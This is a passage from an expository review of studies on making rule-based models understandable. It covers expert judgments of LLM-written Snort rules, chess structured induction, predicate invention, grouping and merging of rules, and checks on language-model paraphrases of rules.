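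AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants, so the study provides no evidence that developers want the raw detail more than doctors do. Giving developers and doctors different details is still a reasonable proposal, but the ratings did not test it, because no participant had to debug the model or advise a patient.

The list also does not show whether never having smoked raised or lowered the predicted risk, which doctors are likely to want to know. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, many people wrongly assumed that a chart of importance showed direction. The neurologists objected to dementia rules in which conditions counted in the wrong direction. If the lymphedema model contained such a condition, a doctor could find it in the raw rules but not in the list.

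There is a problem with the score itself, too. Umbrico and colleagues took it from search engines, which treat a word as informative if it is frequent in a few documents and rare elsewhere. They count each rule as a document and each factor as a word, then reverse the scale so that factors in many rules should come first. Suppose that seven rules apply to a patient, all with the same number of conditions and covering equally many people, and that a factor appears once in each of k rules. Before the reversal, its score is proportional to

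k × ln(7 / k)

| Rules that contain the factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before reversal | 1.95 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0 |

After the reversal, the lowest value ranks as the most relevant. A factor in all seven rules comes first, as intended, but a factor in only one rule ranks above a factor in four. A doctor who sees only the finished list can't detect this. People may well find the list clearer than the rules, but the study did not check whether the list helped them understand the prediction better.

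### Security rules written by a language model

Intrusion detection systems watch a computer network and raise an alert when traffic matches a rule. In Snort, a widely used free system, a rule's conditions specify the traffic's type, source, destination and contents. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked security experts to judge Snort rules that a language model had written from descriptions of a network and its known weaknesses.

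These rules were generated, not learned from labelled traffic. A learned rule at least fits its training cases, and its typical fault is an accidental pattern like those in the dementia lists. The automatic checks on the generated rules covered only grammar, so a rule could pass them and still search for an attack in the wrong place.

The team contacted 137 people and analysed the answers of ten. These participants had between one and more than ten years of experience with detection systems, and eight were researchers or academics. For each rule, they saw a description of the network and decided whether the rule was correct for it. The rules came from the best-performing model, and the team had already removed those with obvious inventions or poor explanations.

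| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the rule correct for this network? | 37.5% yes |
| Would you deploy it as it is? | More than 70% no |
| How much effort would a repair take (1 to 5)? | 4.25 on average |
| Did the model's explanation help you understand the rule (1 to 5)? | About 3 on average |
| Would you trust the system to deploy rules by itself (1 to 5)? | 2.0 on average |

The experts found the explanations moderately helpful for reading the rules, but still judged most of the rules unacceptable. One expert thought an engineer would have to research the weakness from scratch before changing anything, although another considered a rule nearly ready and needing only tuning. Di Filippo and colleagues write that the experts found the rules relatively easy to modify, but the rating behind that statement was 2.6 out of 5, which fits poorly with both the statement and the high estimates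 of effort.

Unlike the neurologists, these experts gave reasons, and many of their objections depended on specialist knowledge. One pointed out that a rule checked port 22 for a program that uses port 2222. Another found a rule whose message described an attack on one service while its conditions matched a different one. A third doubted that a cut-off of 100 alerts within 300 seconds was enough to indicate an attack that overwhelms a server. A layperson could follow all three rules without seeing any of these problems.

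The most common complaint was that the rules were too general. They typically had three to five conditions besides the basic ones about source and destination, fewer than rules in public collections. One expert wanted "many more checks". Laypeople sometimes prefer longer rules without having to use them, but these experts had a practical reason to want them, because each extra condition can exclude some harmless traffic and an analyst has to investigate every false alarm.

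Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experience is critical, because the four most experienced participants rejected 11 of their 16 rules with high confidence. If all ten participants judged four rules each, as the percentages imply, the other six rejected 14 of 24. The rejection rates would then be 69% and 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also suggests that larger networks made the task harder, but each network came with a different rule, so differences in the judgments could equally reflect the quality of the rules.

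More importantly, the study did not establish which rules were faulty. The experts clearly found real faults, but we don't know how many they missed, and a rule that six of ten people accepted might still have been wrong. Most of the experts said that if a reviewer approved a rule and it then missed an attack, the reviewer would bear most of the responsibility. Researchers could estimate how often that would happen by changing a port or a cut-off in some rules known to work and counting how many of the changes experts overlook.

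## Grouping, naming and rewording conditions

The security experts wanted more conditions in their rules, and learned rule sets often need many conditions to be accurate. A developer who can't shorten a rule set can still try to make the same logic easier to read by grouping conditions that have the same effect, naming the groups, and rewriting whole rules as ordinary English sentences. Chess researchers began working on this in the early 1980s, when some learned models turned out to be accurate but unreadable.

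### A chess endgame in nine parts

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, described a decision tree that the program ID3 had learned from every possible position in one chess endgame. The tree made no mistakes, but chess experts could not understand any of it. It was "just a total blackout", according to Michie, whom Gaines quotes in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, looked for a way to learn "brain-compatible" trees, which a person can understand and apply mentally to a chess position. In his harder test, White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move there are 209,718 legal positions, and White can win 129,825 of them (62%).

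His method, structured induction, starts with an expert who lists the few facts that decide the result. If a programmer can write a direct test for a fact, it becomes an ordinary condition. Otherwise it becomes a smaller problem with its own list of facts. The learner then works from the bottom up, fitting a small tree to each problem. Each finished tree gets a name, and the tree above uses it as a single condition. For this endgame the method produced nine trees, each with between four and seven features. Written as a rule list, the top tree is:

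- If White can safely capture the rook, then won.
- Else if a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen, then not won.
- Else if White is in stalemate, then not won.
- Else if there is a simple delay to queening, then not won.
- Else if Black has a good delayed skewer threat, then not won.
- Else: won.

A skewer is an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it. A chess player can follow this list easily, but the names stand for a lot of detail. "Simple delay to queening" alone stands for seven of the nine trees.

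Shapiro rated the brain-compatibility of this solution "excellent" and that of trees learned without the division "poor", but his own ratings are weak evidence. The time it took to correct the trees is more persuasive. A complete table of the 209,718 positions later showed that the trees were wrong about 15 of them. Correcting these errors took two hours, whereas comparable errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long. By then, however, the program also printed its reasons for each decision, which must have helped.

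Most of the information in the solution came from the expert's division. Someone who knows only that 62% of positions are won lacks

−0.619 × log₂(0.619) − 0.381 × log₂(0.381) = 0.959 bits

of information about each position, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The nine trees supply all of it, and 61 example positions were enough to learn them. When Shapiro gave the learner the same 61 examples without the division, the resulting trees supplied only 0.151 bits on average. He attributes the difference of 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the division.

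Gaines later had a different program, which could write rules with exceptions, learn the same endgame without dividing it into Shapiro's nine parts. Its solution was about as simple as one built from those parts. But the program still used features that Shapiro and his experts had devised, such as whether the black king is in the rook's way, so the experts had already supplied much of the vocabulary that made the solution readable.

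### When a name is worth defining

Naming part of a model shortens the rest, but readers have to know what the name means. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2016), Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested this trade-off with 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming.

The students read short sets of rules that defined family relations. One version of the rules for "grandparent" used only "father" and "mother", so it had to list four combinations, such as the father of a mother. Another version added a concept called "p1", which meant "father or mother", and defined a grandparent as the p1 of a p1. Some rule-learning programs can create such concepts themselves, which researchers call predicate invention.

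The table counts the rules and conditions in each version, including the two rules that define p1.

| Relation | Without p1 | With p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 24 conditions | 3 rules, 5 conditions |
| Ancestor | 4 rules, 6 conditions | 4 rules, 5 conditions |

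For "grandfather", p1 adds a rule and saves no conditions. p1 saves far more for "great-grandparent", because one rule that uses it three times replaces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Students answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether it held between two people in a family tree. The extra concept did not generally raise their scores. Even for "great-grandparent", the benefit was about 1.6 points out of 7 and not significant (p = 0.09). It also appeared only among students who saw meaningless codes in place of "father" and "mother" and did not have to name the relation before answering.

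Familiar words seemed to help more. Students who saw "father" and "mother" scored higher on all four relations than those who saw the codes, but the difference was significant only for "grandfather" (1.55 points, p = 0.03).

Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", they scored 5.75 on average, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. A student who understands the rules will do better at both tasks, so this difference does not show that finding a name improves understanding. Schmid and colleagues had some students name the relation before answering the questions, and this generally did not help. In a pilot with 16 students who were more experienced, however, some chose to write down names for the relations before answering, so readers may invent names when they find them useful.

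"P1" is an arbitrary label, as was "windy", which slowed people down in the alien experiments. Neither study tested group names that readers already know, such as the chess terms in Shapiro's list.

Readers don't need to look up a familiar name, but they may not notice if its definition differs from what they expect. A doctor who reads "poorly controlled diabetes" in a rule will assume the usual meaning, even if a developer has since added two exceptions to the definition. When working on a simpler endgame, Shapiro's team had often altered features to correct single errors, and he calls the results "cumbersome and internally opaque". Names also save less work for someone who must read every definition to approve the model.

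People can also benefit from rules without familiar names. A follow-up with 43 students disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem. Of the 22 students who first had to find the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7, and did significantly better once they saw rules a computer had learned.

### Groups without names

Developers can avoid the problem of unfamiliar names by leaving a group unnamed. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) use the example of a flower that has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves, and it grows in water or mud. They simplify explanations of such rules by grouping and removal. Grouping replaces "grows in water" with "grows in water or mud", because both habitats have the same effect.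 Removal drops "spiky leaves" if every flower under consideration has them.

Both changes are allowed only if they leave the answer the same for every case in a chosen collection. The shortened rule may be wrong about a flower outside that collection whose leaves are not spiky. If every patient in a hospital's records were over 28.5, a developer could drop the age condition from R2 without changing the answer for any of them. The new rule would misclassify an inactive 20-year-old with a glucose of 140.

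In the experiment, people recruited through Prolific learned about cacti, flowers and mushrooms. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new specimens from memory. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97: 19 saw full explanations, 19 saw grouped ones, 15 saw ones with irrelevant details removed, and 44 saw ones with both changes.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Answer time |
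|---|---|---|
| All four groups | p = 0.049 | p = 0.001 |
| Grouping against full | Grouping better (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal against full | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both changes against full | Both better (p = 0.016) | Both faster (p = 0.018) |
| Both changes against grouping | No significant difference | Both faster (p = 0.017) |

The overall p-value for accuracy is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so slightly different answers from a few people could have made the result non-significant. The p-values for pairs of groups are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and neither accuracy result would meet the corrected threshold for six comparisons, about 0.0083. The benefit of grouping is therefore plausible but needs a larger test.

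The result for time is stronger, and its pairwise test does correct for multiple comparisons. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details reduces effort, because people who saw explanations with both grouping and removal were faster than people who saw only grouping. Removal alone did not make people significantly faster than full explanations did, but that group had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

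Grouping may have improved accuracy partly by giving people more information. Someone who reads "needs water, because it grows in water" has to guess whether mud would also count, while someone who reads "water or mud" knows that it does. This would be a good reason to group conditions when explaining single cases, but it would not apply to a printed rule set, which already lists both habitats.

Saribatur and colleagues suggest that removal may not have improved accuracy because the full explanations were already simple enough. Ai and colleagues found in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021) that explanations can harm people's performance as well as help it. Saribatur and colleagues cite that paper for the point that explanations help only with tasks of intermediate complexity. If they are right, a simplification that works for a model with 20 rules might make no difference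 for one with three.

People did not rate the simplified explanations as more useful, and their confidence did not differ significantly between groups, so a developer who relied on such ratings would have missed the gain in speed.

### Broader rules with exceptions

Grouping can also shorten a whole rule set without changing its answers. Gaines gives an example from a rook-against-knight endgame, in which a standard learner produced 15 rules with 45 conditions to sort 647 cases into "safe" and "lost". Six of the rules lead to "lost". They share three conditions, and each adds one of two conditions about the knight's distance from other pieces and one of three about the rook's. One rule can replace all six if it allows "or" within each of those two places. The nine rules for "safe" then become the default:

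- The game is safe, unless the three shared conditions hold, and one of the knight conditions holds, and one of the rook conditions holds.

The new version has seven conditions when written Gaines's way. It gives the same answer as the old version in all 647 cases, 613 of which fall under the default.

Models with hundreds of rules may be too long to read even after removing repetition. To help people understand such models, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, merge rules with similar conclusions into a broader rule whose ranges include those of all the merged rules. This gives up exact agreement with the original model.

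In their example, one rule predicts a walk of 35 to 40 minutes if the wind is at most 5 km/h, and another predicts 30 to 35 minutes if the wind is between 5 and 10 km/h. The merged rule predicts 30 to 40 minutes for any wind up to 10 km/h. A third rule, which predicts 25 to 30 minutes for winds between 8 and 10 km/h, becomes an exception to the merged rule.

To show how rough a merged rule is, Adilova and colleagues calculate

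coherence = rules inside the merged rule that agree with it / all rules inside it

The merged rule counts as one of the rules inside it, so the coherence here is 3/4, or 0.75. The user sets the minimum coherence. A lower minimum gives a shorter description with more exceptions.

Merging R1 and R2 of the medical rule set shows what this can cost. R1 has no limit on age or activity and R2 has none on BMI, so a rule broad enough to include both can keep only the lower glucose cut-off:

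- If glucose is over 127.5, then high risk.

One condition has replaced five, and the coherence score is a perfect 1 because R1 and R2 both lead to "high risk". But the merged rule is wrong about many patients. In the first section's invented data, 100 patients whom R1 did not cover had a glucose over 127.5, and R2 applied to 53 of them. The merged rule also classes the other 47 as high risk, while the model does so only for those who match R3. The coherence score doesn't reflect these errors because it is based on the number of rules, not patients, and "low risk" is a default with no rule of its own.

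Adilova and colleagues intend merged rules only to describe the model, not to classify new cases. Readers can open a merged rule to see the originals. A doctor could learn from the merged medical rule that glucose matters a great deal, but would need R1 and R2 to classify a patient.

### Plain English from a language model

A language model can, in principle, put rules into sentences without merging or removing anything. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) tried this on rules learned from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. These rules are hard to read partly because the links have labels such as "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team".

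Three people rated the explanations of 100 rules for correctness and clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation was correct if it included every part of the rule in the right logical order, and clear if it was natural and easy to understand. For the first row of the table, the model received the rule and some background on the labels. For the other rows, it also received a description of what kind of thing each variable stood for, and it reasoned step by step.

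| Model | Clarity | Correctness, all rules | Correctness, one condition | Correctness, two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic instructions | 4.12 | 3.94 | 4.22 | 3.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.26 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.53 | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.70 | 4.67 | 4.80 | 4.61 |

All three models did worse on rules with two conditions than on rules with one. With basic instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored lower on rules with long labels made by joining two links (3.63) than on rules with simple links (4.04). Gemini's gap was much smaller (4.63 against 4.70). Newer models are far more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes than these three.

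But even the harder rules in this test were short. The learner allowed at most two conditions and a conclusion, so R2, which has three conditions, would have been too long. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would reword a long rule with several cut-offs and a "not".

The clarity scores also came from readers who were unusually well prepared. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in a longer paper also called *Rule2Text*, report that the raters had experience with logic and had been trained in the databases' labels. They saw each explanation beside its rule and an example of the rule in use. An explanation may seem clear to someone who has just read the rule, yet leave a newcomer unsure what it covers. To test this, researchers would have to give some people only the rules and others only the explanations, and ask both groups to classify the same cases.

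### Checking a paraphrase against its rule

A fluent sentence can differ in meaning from the rule it replaces, and readers who see only the sentence cannot tell. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li describe a language model that narrowed a rule about athletes in general to tennis players. The model had inferred the kind of person from three randomly chosen examples, all involving tennis. Anyone relying on its explanation would have thought the rule did not apply to swimmers.

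A paraphrase can also make a rule sound more certain than it is. Gemini paraphrased a rule linking luxury resorts to high prices as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." This is shorter than an "if-then" sentence, but it reads as a plain fact. The learner kept any rule that was right at least 10% of the time, so a sentence worded the same way could describe a rule that is usually wrong. Adding the rule's accuracy, such as "in 8 of 10 cases", would prevent this.

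People make mistakes in paraphrases too. When Gaines put a second version of the chess rules into words, one conclusion changed from "safe" to "won", although the model has no "won" class.

A second language model can help find errors. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had Gemini score explanations for correctness, and its scores correlated at 0.69 with those of human raters. They report that it consistently detected imperfect explanations, but its exact scores matched the human ones only moderately. Its scores are therefore useful for deciding which sentences to check first, but not for approving a sentence that doctors will use in place of a rule.

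When rules use few features, a developer can avoid much of the risk by using fixed phrases. A template that always turns "age over 28.5" into "aged 29 or older" uses the same number in every rule. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues rejected templates because large knowledge graphs yield thousands of rules, but the medical rule set has only five features.

A developer who uses a freer paraphrase can test it with a few well-chosen cases. For example, R2 might become "older, inactive patients with high glucose are at high risk". The first case should only just match the original rule, and each of the other three should fail one condition as narrowly as possible. All four patients have a BMI of 25, so R1 and R3 do not apply.

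| Glucose | Age | Physically active | Answer from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29 | no | high risk |
| 127 | 29 | no | low risk |
| 128 | 28 | no | low risk |
| 128 | 29 | yes | low risk |

Someone who has seen only the paraphrase then classifies the four patients. Few people would call a 29-year-old "older", so the first case would probably reveal the problem.
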